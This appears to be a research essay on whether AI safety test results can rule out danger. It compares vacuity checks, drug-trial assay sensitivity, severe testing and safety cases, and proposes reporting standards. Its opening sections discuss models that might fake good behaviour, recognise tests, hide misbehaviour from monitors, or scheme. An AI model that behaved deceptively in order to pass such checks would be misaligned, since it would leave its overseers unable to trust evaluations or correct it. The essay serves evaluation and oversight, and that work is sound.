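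Anthropic researchers who had worked on the card replied that they hadn't trained the model against a fixed set of deception tests. They said they had also examined earlier models and early versions of this one, and that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. One of them conceded that repeatedly adjusting a model until the best testers found nothing would create much the same problem, only later.

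Anthropic's researchers also said that their assessment of Claude Opus 4 wasn't a safety case and that it was reasonable to come away nervous. One researcher's main reason for thinking that the model wasn't faking good behaviour was that it lacked the ability. That is a good reason if the model is weak, but it depends on an upper bound on the model's ability to deceive. The evidence on this was mixed, because in one set of tests Opus 4 was worse at hiding bad behaviour than generally weaker models. Anthropic had harmless explanations for this result but no strong assurance that they were right.

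### Many weak lines of evidence

The system card omits much of the evidence that reassured the researchers, because it came from many small, informal experiments. Each experiment gave only weak evidence, but weak evidence can become strong when combined. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely" by combining four arguments that individually make it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training methods used for the new models, and tests of the new models' behaviour.

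The combined strength of four such arguments depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of four checks a third of the time, and an acceptable model would always pass. If the checks are independent, a misaligned model has a 1 in 81 chance of passing all four. A reviewer who initially put the chance of misalignment at 10% should lower it to about 0.14% if the model passes all four.

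Suppose instead that one misaligned model in five is good enough at hiding its misalignment to pass every check, and that the others pass each check a sixth of the time. Misaligned models still pass each check a third of the time overall, so each check on its own is as informative as before. But they now pass all four about 20% of the time, so the reviewer should end with a 2.2% probability that the model is misaligned. Further checks that the same models could pass would hardly lower that figure. A check that they couldn't control, such as an examination of the training data, might lower it a lot.

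The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may hide things better, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Either problem could weaken several of the report's arguments at once.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Like nostalgebraist, they weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

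METR describes its review as relatively lightweight because it saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends on an upper bound on capability. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the relevant abilities were improving rapidly. To reach the same judgement about Anthropic's next models, reviewers would need new evidence that those models are also incapable of serious harm, or evidence about their alignment that the August report didn't provide.

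## How do other fields reject empty results?

Hardware engineers, drug regulators, philosophers of statistics and safety engineers have all dealt with good results that a faulty product could also have produced. Most of their remedies are older than modern AI testing, so critics have had time to find their weak points.

### Hardware verification

Chip designers use programs called model checkers, which search a design's possible behaviour for any run that breaks a stated rule. One common rule is that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement. If the design never makes a request, no run can break the rule, so the model checker reports that the rule holds. This can happen by accident, for example when an engineer describing the chip's surroundings leaves the reset signal switched on, so that the chip never starts.

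Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM (1997) reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that about 20% of rules typically held trivially in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the description of the surroundings.

An engineer can detect a vacuous pass by checking a second rule:

1. Check the original rule. If it fails, the model checker shows a run that breaks it, and the engineer has a fault to fix.
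2. If it holds, replace the acknowledgement with something impossible. The new rule requires something impossible to follow every request, so it can hold only if there are no requests.
3. Check the new rule. If it also holds, the original pass was vacuous.
4. If the new rule fails, the run that breaks it must contain a request. The original rule holds, so that request gets its acknowledgement, and the engineer has an example of the rule at work.

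Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the general method as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to cover more kinds of rules and to examine their parts more closely. In this example, the engineer can also replace "every request" with "every moment". If an acknowledgement eventually follows every moment, the requests make no difference. The acknowledgement signal may be stuck on, or the design may harmlessly send acknowledgements at regular intervals.

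Engineers therefore can't treat every warning of a vacuous pass as a fault. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) report that users have dismissed some of these warnings, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. They propose looking only for rules whose triggering condition never arises, such as a rule about requests in a design that makes none. In their experience, such a rule always indicates a problem, and checking for them adds almost nothing to the running time.

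*Timed Vacuity* reports that most industrial model checkers now include some form of vacuity detection, and it extends the idea to rules with time limits. But a rule can pass the check and still be a poor rule. If the rule is that every request is eventually acknowledged, a single run with one request is enough to show that it applies to something. A chip that took an hour to acknowledge each request would satisfy this rule non-vacuously but be unusable.

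### Drug trials

A company can show that a new drug works with a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the drug is about as good as an old drug that works. The company first chooses a margin, which is the shortfall it wants to rule out. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the drugs excludes a shortfall that large.

However, the two drugs would also look alike if neither had any effect. A joint guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European and Japanese counterparts, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), addresses this problem. It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Trials often lack this ability. In depression, anxiety, angina, seasonal allergies and several other conditions, they often fail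 to show that drugs known to work are better than a placebo, because many patients improve anyway or the drugs' effects are small or variable.

The most direct solution is a trial with three groups, who receive the new drug, the old drug or a placebo. These invented results show what the placebo group adds:

| Trial | Recovered on old drug | Recovered on new drug | Recovered on placebo | Conclusion |
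|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49% | 30% | The new drug works |
| B | 50% | 31% | 30% | The new drug has little or no effect |
| C | 50% | 49% | 48% | The trial couldn't detect even a drug known to work |

Trials A and C would look the same without the placebo group. The comparison with placebo makes a large enough trial A good evidence for the new drug, while trial C is evidence only of a problem with the trial.

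Carelessness can also help an inferior drug pass a non-inferiority trial. Suppose that 60% of patients recover if they take the old drug, 45% if they take the new one and 40% if they take neither. If half the patients in each group forget their pills, the recovery rates become 50% and 42.5%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5, so the new drug would pass a large trial with a margin of 10 points. In a trial against a placebo, the same carelessness would make the new drug look worse, so the company would have a strong reason to prevent it. Even in a non-inferiority trial, the company has some reason to measure precisely, because imprecise measurements widen the confidence interval and make it harder to pass.

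The guideline also limits the margin to the smallest benefit over a placebo that the old drug can reliably be expected to have. If that benefit is 12 points, a new drug that is less than 10 points worse than the old drug is still more than 2 points better than a placebo. With a margin of 15, a drug could pass while being almost 3 points worse than a placebo. When a drug prevents deaths, the margin usually has to be small enough that the new drug keeps a substantial part of the old drug's benefit.

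Researchers generally can't give patients a placebo instead of a treatment that prevents death or irreversible harm. They can sometimes give everyone the standard treatment and add either the new drug or a placebo. Otherwise, they have to rely on earlier trials that regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and show that the new trial had similar patients, doses and methods. This evidence becomes less relevant as diagnosis and treatment change. The guideline states that if a company can't provide such evidence, a finding of non-inferiority "cannot be considered informative with respect to efficacy".

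The same reasoning applies to side effects. Suppose a company finds that its allergy pill causes no more drowsiness than a placebo. To show that the trial would have detected drowsiness, the company should ordinarily include a third group that takes a pill known to cause drowsiness. That group would be a positive control, like the models that AI testers deliberately build to misbehave.

### Severe testing

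Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives a general version of this requirement in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Mayo calls such a test severe. The requirement is meant to exclude evidence that is easy to find even for false claims, for example by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Popper also wanted severe tests, but Mayo measures severity by how often a test would catch an error.

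Suppose an engineer claims that a medical pump fails in fewer than 1% of uses, and it works in all 300 independent trials. If the claim is false, the failure rate is at least 1%. At exactly 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 300 trials is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%

At higher failure rates the chance is even greater, so the claim has passed with a severity of at least 95.1%. If the pump had failed once, the severity would be the chance of seeing more than one failure. The table gives the severity for several claims:

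| Claim about the failure rate | No failures in 300 trials | One failure in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Below 1% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Below 0.5% | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Below 0.1% | 25.9% | 3.7% |

The clean result is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1% but poor evidence that it is below 0.1%, because a pump with a 0.1% failure rate would probably have worked in all 300 trials too. A developer therefore can't call a test severe without naming the claim it is supposed to support.

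Bayesians such as Howson (1997, *Error Probabilities in Error*) object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose only one pump in 1,000 is sound, and a test passes every sound pump and catches 95% of faulty ones. When a pump passes, the claim that it is sound has a severity of 95%. But among 1,000 pumps, one sound pump and about 50 faulty ones will pass, so a pump that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound.

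Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. In her view, knowing what share of a factory's pumps are sound doesn't settle how good the evidence is about one particular pump. That may be right as an account of evidence, but a hospital deciding whether to install the pump needs the 2%. Severity is more useful for a new kind of pump, when nobody knows what share are sound and any starting probability would be a guess.

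Bayesians also disagree with Mayo about whether a tester's plans matter. Suppose one developer plans to test a pump in a single batch of 300 trials. Another plans to run a second batch if the first contains a failure, and to report whichever batch is clean. Both get a first batch with no failures. At a failure rate of 1%, the second developer had a 9.6% chance of getting a clean batch to report, so the severity falls from 95.1% to 90.4%. A Bayesian who knows that this was the first batch would treat the two results as identical, because the same pump passed the same trials. If the reader can't tell whether the developer discarded an earlier batch, both Mayo and the Bayesian have a reason to give the result less weight.

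### Limits of reliability testing

For some critical equipment in civil aircraft, the required failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. Even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test software to measure very low failure rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure on average, and a reliable estimate needs several. Tests of expensive fault-tolerant systems rarely use more than ten copies.

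Speeding up the tests helps only if the system receives few inputs. The next table shows the expected test time if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second:

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a month has few chances to fail during a flight, so it can meet the requirement with a much higher failure rate per input. Flight-control software typically handles at least ten inputs per second, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

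Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the frequent bugs show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one program whose failure rate fell steadily as engineers removed its bugs. The engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

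Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that software will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run without failure for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must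 essentially have believed before the test that the software would last that long.

Evidence other than testing provides less support than engineers might hope. If a development method has produced sufficiently reliable software ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail to do so next time. A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence gave more confidence than testing alone, but not nearly enough.

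These results don't show that the software is unreliable. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable, but engineers learned this by watching many copies in use. Before release, software that meets the requirement and software that misses it by a factor of 1,000 would usually both pass testing without a failure.

When very low failure rates can't be demonstrated, standards have mostly required good engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticised the aviation standard DO-178B for this. In their paraphrase, the standard requires a very low failure rate, but because nobody can demonstrate it, certifiers accept another method that is insufficient. They would prefer regulators to admit that their confidence is limited, refuse the system, or openly set a less demanding requirement. The last choice is political because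 it concerns how much risk the public should accept.

Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheap computers now allow much longer simulated tests, though engineers then have to worry more about the accuracy of the simulation and the correctness of the program that judges the results. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of at most one in 10 million each time it was called on, and a later British reactor design needed one in a billion.

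### Confirmation measures in safety cases

Since testing alone can't support such claims, engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to build one. They require each piece of evidence to distinguish a claim from its denial, which they call the counterclaim. They also want engineers to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and to record how they dealt with each.

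Engineers use a test oracle to judge whether a program's outputs are correct. In one example, engineers claim that their oracle is sound because it performed well on the previous version of the program, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The oracle would have performed just as well on the old version even if it misjudged outputs under the new requirements, so its record doesn't show whether it is sound now.

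Confirmation measures express this comparison as a number. Let P(e|c) be the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) its probability if the claim is false. I. J. Good's measure, which grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of P(e|c) / P(e|not c). For a claim of safety, this ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so the logarithm is positive when the evidence supports the claim.

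Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum:

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

| P(e\|c) | P(e\|not c) | Good's measure | Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.2 bits | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.2 bits | −0.8 |

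Both measures give zero for evidence like the oracle's record and a negative number for evidence against the claim. They differ for strong evidence. The evidence in the third row multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 99 and the evidence in the fourth by 9,999, but Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure rises by only about 0.02 from the third row to the fourth. Good's measure would be more useful to a regulator who needs to tell these two cases apart.

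Neither measure depends on how probable the claim was at the start. If 99% of oracles are sound, an engineer can be 99% confident that this one is sound both before and after seeing its irrelevant record. The factory pump was the opposite case, because the evidence was good but the claim remained improbable. A safety case therefore needs to report both how probable a claim is and how much each piece of evidence contributed.

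Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these probabilities in most cases, and suggest judgements such as "low" or "high" instead. An assessor who expects the system to be safe can still misjudge how likely the evidence would be if the system were dangerous. But confirmation measures require the assessor to consider that question, and *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends them partly for that reason, to reduce bias.

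*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to a safety case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks and finds two gaps in the method. It sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, and it lets assessors set aside a remaining doubt and weigh the rest of the evidence. For example, one claim in the case is that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. Assessors could rate the evidence for detection highly even though nobody knows whether detection happens within a day. The paper concludes that if that doubt is serious and nobody can remove it, the whole case has failed.

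The counterclaim may also be too vague to compare with anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on Assurance 2.0, tried its method on a scheming AI coding agent and on a future superintelligence. It was easier to list the ways the coding agent could cause harm. An assessor who can't describe how a superintelligence would cause harm can hardly estimate what evidence to expect if the superintelligence were going to do so.

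### Finding out what a false claim would look like

In all four fields, people judge a good result by asking how the test would have behaved if the claim were false. The fields differ mainly in how they find the answer. A hardware engineer can have a computer check the altered rule and get an exact answer. Drug researchers observe what happens to patients who receive no active drug. Mayo's severity and the reliability calculations rely on a statistical model, so they can be wrong if trials that look independent aren't. In Assurance 2.0, the answer is usually an expert's judgement, which may be impossible to check. Where there are questions with known answers, one way to check such judgements is Cooke's accuracy threshold, which gives no weight to experts who do badly on those questions.

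The fields also differ in what they can do about an empty result. The hardware engineer can correct the rule and run the model checker again. A drug company may need a new trial, which could take years and still fail to distinguish the drug from the placebo. An engineer who needs to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour may have no feasible test, and would then have to change the claim, the system or the decision.

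Drug researchers also hide from patients and doctors which treatment each patient is getting, because knowing could change how they behave. For example, patients who know they are taking the real drug may report better results. Tests of pumps and chips don't need this protection because these devices can't recognise a test, but some AI models can.

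## What should a standard for AI safety evidence require?

Chip designers and drug regulators have specific checks for uninformative results. AI developers mostly work under voluntary guidance, which gives more detail on how to run and report tests than on whether a dangerous system would also have passed them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

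- internal validity, meaning results "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting"
- external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- reproducibility, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A result could meet all three and still be uninformative. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 laboratory problems so hard that a model could help build a weapon without solving any of them. The model's score of zero may be accurate, reproducible and a good guide to how it would handle such problems in real use, but a dangerous model would also have scored zero.

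Some of the Code's provisions could expose this. It mentions statistical power, but only as an example of how to demonstrate internal validity. It also lists as a possible evaluation method "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait. These could serve as positive controls, but the Code doesn't require developers to report how often their tests detect them. It is firmer on elicitation, requiring testers to be at least as good at it as the attackers they are worried about.

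Developers must also define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. A developer could satisfy that clause trivially by describing a tier so extreme that no model could reach it. But the developer also has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the clause's effect depends heavily on how critically the EU's AI Office reads the justification.

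The Code lets developers express risk as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of percentages, with no limit on how wide the range can be. An estimate of 0 to 100% would fit the format, but it would hardly support a release, because developers may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation.

A weaker point is the exemption that lets developers release a model without an outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks. If both models get every question right, the comparison can't show that the new one is more capable, so it lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The developer must also foresee no materially different danger and know of no difference that would materially raise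 the risk, but those conditions help only with dangers the developer has noticed.

### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. One comes close to a rule against uninformative results: developers should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

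STREAM gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has it. A developer who follows STREAM has to explain this difference in the strength of the evidence.

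STREAM grades only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed". A developer can even get full marks on the criterion about ruling abilities in or out by disclosing that a test contributes little to the safety assessment. STREAM would therefore let readers see that an honestly reported test was uninformative, but it would not reject the test.

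Developers may withhold hazardous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. This is sensible for biology, but readers then have to rely on that body to notice if a test was too weak.

### American guidance and commitments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. Consistent practices for the "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" of evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary.

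For a companion document on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that a more flexible family of statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better uncertainty intervals would help readers identify results that are uninformative because the sample was small, but not tests on which dangerous and harmless models get the same score, because the interval around that score could be very narrow.

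NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A tailored test can fit a system's real use much better than a general benchmark. But an organisation could also design a test that any system would pass, so somebody else needs to check the design.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum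 standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised and recorded the results correctly, but never check whether those tests could have detected a dangerous model. Whether these auditors check this will depend on their instructions and on the standards due in January.

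### Six requirements

A standard aimed at empty results could require developers to:

1. name the claim and the rival claim it has to beat
2. report a measure of informativeness beside every guarantee
3. show that a trivial system, such as one that always refuses or lists every answer, would fail
4. run a positive control
5. state in advance which result would count against safety
6. tie the result to a decision.

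The first requirement matters because a result can support a narrow claim but give little support to a broader one. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives less support to claims about other sciences, and very little to claims about general reasoning. Stanford HAI wants developers to state which claims their evaluations support before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform.

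Naming the rival adds what Bloomfield and Rushby call the counterclaim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare an AI system with an existing one that was never formally certified. The claim that the new system is no worse than the old one rules out little unless someone knows how safe the old one was.

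The right measure of informativeness depends on the guarantee. It might be the size of a prediction set, the width of an interval, an answer rate or a likelihood ratio. For filtered answers, Chen and colleagues' non-vacuous factuality is a partial measure.

The third requirement is the easiest to check, because testers can often work out a trivial system's score without running anything. It resembles hardware engineers' checks for vacuous passes. However, a nearly trivial system can still pass. For example, a model that refuses 99% of requests might pass a test that a model refusing all of them would fail, so developers should report how much better their system scores than the trivial one.

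Kaur calls for a positive control, for much the same reason that drug regulators want evidence of assay sensitivity. Kaur also wants developers to publicly register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a test as unimportant after seeing a disappointing result.

The last requirement prevents developers from collecting results that couldn't change their decisions. If a company would release its model whatever the outcome of a test, the test is no evidence that the company's release decisions are careful, however informative the result is about the model.

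### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur turns several of these requirements into a form with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. Suppose a developer runs 520 independent prompts and sees no harmful answers. A dangerous model would give harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The regulator starts with even odds of danger and considers a wrong release 100 times as costly as a wrong delay. Some of the fields would then read as follows:

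| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One prompt, answered once |
| Trials | 520 |
| Harmful answers | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on the harm rate | 0.57% |
| Likelihood ratio needed for release | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.77 |
| Strongest claim supported | The harm rate is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence |

A press release could truthfully announce "no harmful answers in 520 tests", but the form shows that this result falls far short of what the regulator needs.

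The field for the trial unit prevents a common confusion between the rate per prompt and the rate per response. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%, 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the others produced none, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

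Other fields cover how much the results change when testers reword the prompts and how well the model resists kinds of attack its developer hasn't seen. In the last field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out and, if so, what other evidence it relies on.

Kaur argues that completing the form mostly requires laboratories to report what they already know. The main exceptions are how often a test correctly flags dangerous models and how often it wrongly flags acceptable ones, which most laboratories would have to measure first.

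A developer could also fill in the form using favourable assumptions. If it defined a dangerous model as one with a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable model as one with a rate of 0.5%, the same 520 clean answers would give a likelihood ratio of 0.07 instead of 0.77. The regulator should therefore set these rates, or at least approve them before the test.

Kaur's proposals cover more of the six requirements than the EU Code or STREAM:

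| Requirement | EU Code | STREAM | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the claim and its rival | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Report informativeness | Optional | In words | Yes |
| Show that a trivial system would fail | No | No | No |
| Run a positive control | Optional | No | Yes |
| State in advance what would count against safety | Partly | Developer reports whether it did | Yes |
| Tie the result to a decision | Yes | Partly | Yes |

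The gap in the third row is easy to overlook when a test concerns only harm. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would pass Kaur's test of 520 prompts, and the form would record the result, perhaps correctly, as evidence of safety.

### Whether the records support the claim

An auditor can't check any of this if the developer kept only the final score. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes measuring how much of the decision behind a safety claim others could reconstruct from the test records.

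Suppose two companies each report that their AI agent refused to delete a customer's files. One kept a full record of the agent's actions, its permissions, the rules in force and what the monitoring system could see. The other recorded only "passed". An auditor can check the first company's record to see whether the agent had permission to delete the files. If it didn't, the test shows little about whether the agent would have refused.

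Solozobov's full metric covers eight properties of a decision. Besides those in the example, they include whether someone could assign responsibility for the decision, whether the agent may have known it was being tested, and whether testers could replay the decision under different conditions. Replaying it with permission granted would show whether the agent still refuses.

The released software scores records against a simpler list of twelve fields. On four existing sets of records that looked alike, the scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, where 1 is complete. None of the records was good enough for a replay. In an artificial example, a release check based on the score blocked a system with sparse records (0.542) and passed a version with fuller ones (0.667).

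This early demonstration used no new tests of models, and only one of the sources was a real evaluation framework. A high score also wouldn't make a result informative. A developer could keep perfect records of a test that every model passes, and the records would help an auditor discover the problem only if the auditor looked for it.

### Four cases

Suppose a company claims that 95% of its medical assistant's filtered answers contain no false claims. If the filter leaves 60% of answers empty, all the errors fall among the other 40%, so one in eight of the answers patients see contains a false claim. Under the standard, the company would have to report the error rate among visible answers, the share of answers that are empty, and the share that resolve the patient's question. A filter that deleted every answer would score 100% on the original measure but resolve no questions. If the decision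 is whether patients may read the answers without a doctor checking them, the company should also state in advance what error rate among visible answers would be too high.

A developer who reports that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests would have to report how often it refuses harmless requests that look similar. The difference between the two rates is a simple summary. If the model refuses 1% of the harmless requests, it scores 98 percentage points, and if it refuses 90% of them, it scores 9. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero. The developer could also test a version without safety training as a positive control. If that version also refused most of the harmful requests, the test would provide little evidence about the effect of the training. The difference doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, so the developer would need separate figures for questions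 about viruses and questions about household chemicals.

The standard would require a developer who reports a proved bound to also report what people could have known without the proof. For the image classifier that Melis and colleagues certified for 35.8% of images, the developer would also give the 10% that a constant answer would score and the network's 36.7% accuracy under attack. The developer would also have to list the changes to an image that the proof covers and explain why those changes matter in use.

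The most useful control for a proof is a system known to be safe. A sound verifier never passes a system that breaks the stated rule, but it often fails to prove that a safe system is safe. Developers could measure how often this failure occurs by running the verifier on small networks they have already shown to be safe by checking every input.

The fourth case is a model that fails a hacking task in all eight of its attempts. To show that these failures are informative, the developer could give the same task and tools to a model known to have the ability. If that model succeeds in half of its attempts, it would fail eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, assuming independent attempts. If it succeeds in one attempt in twenty, it would fail all eight 66% of the time, and the tested model's eight failures would be weak evidence. The developer would also have to describe the elicitation,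 say beforehand whether one success in eight would count against safety, and explain why an attacker would need to be able to do this task.

### Overclaiming, missing rates and weak evidence

A standard that rewards informative claims could encourage developers to claim too much precision. If regulators approve models with narrow risk estimates, companies will produce narrow estimates. The obvious answer is to require validity first, so that regulators give credit for a narrow estimate only if the estimator's earlier intervals contained the true value as often as claimed.

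Checking a developer's intervals against outcomes works only with a long enough record. Suppose a developer's "90%" intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. If a regulator checks five of them and requires at least four to be right, the developer will pass about a third of the time. If the regulator checks 20 and requires at least 16, the developer will pass only about 5% of the time. Few developers have 20 comparable forecasts to check, so for now regulators should be suspicious of narrow estimates that rest on judgement.

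Another objection is that nobody can estimate some of the rates the standard requires, especially the false-alarm rate. Cautious limits on these rates are sometimes enough. But if a developer can show only that a campaign catches at least half of dangerous models and wrongly flags at most half of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio of a clean run could be 1. The developer should then report that the result may be uninformative.

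A strict standard might also exclude weak evidence that would be useful in combination. Ten clean runs of 520 prompts, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.77, would together cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 13 if all the prompts were independent. A regulator who rejected each run as too weak would lose that evidence. The standard should therefore set its threshold for the whole body of evidence, and require disclosure of the strength of each piece and any cause that could make several pieces fail together. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report show how much can depend on such a cause. Combining results doesn't help if each is uninformative, because ten results with a likelihood ratio of 1 have a combined ratio of 1.

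The requirements would also cost money, and a small developer may not be able to afford a positive control for every danger. The EU Code already lets smaller companies provide less detail in their reports. A standard could also let developers share controls, such as the 56 models with known hidden behaviours in AuditBench. But developers could learn to pass tests on public controls, so an independent body would need to keep some controls private.

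### Which side has to provide the evidence

Requiring strong evidence of danger can also protect dangerous products. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that such a requirement can delay regulation. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry used flawed research for decades to promote smoking as safe, and that asbestos and energy companies called their products harmless although their own research contradicted this. If regulators may act only on strong evidence of danger, companies have a reason to keep that evidence weak.

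A standard for safety evidence has to specify which claims it covers. A developer who says a model is safe enough to release should have to show that their tests would have detected a dangerous model. A critic who wants a delay doesn't necessarily have to meet the same threshold.

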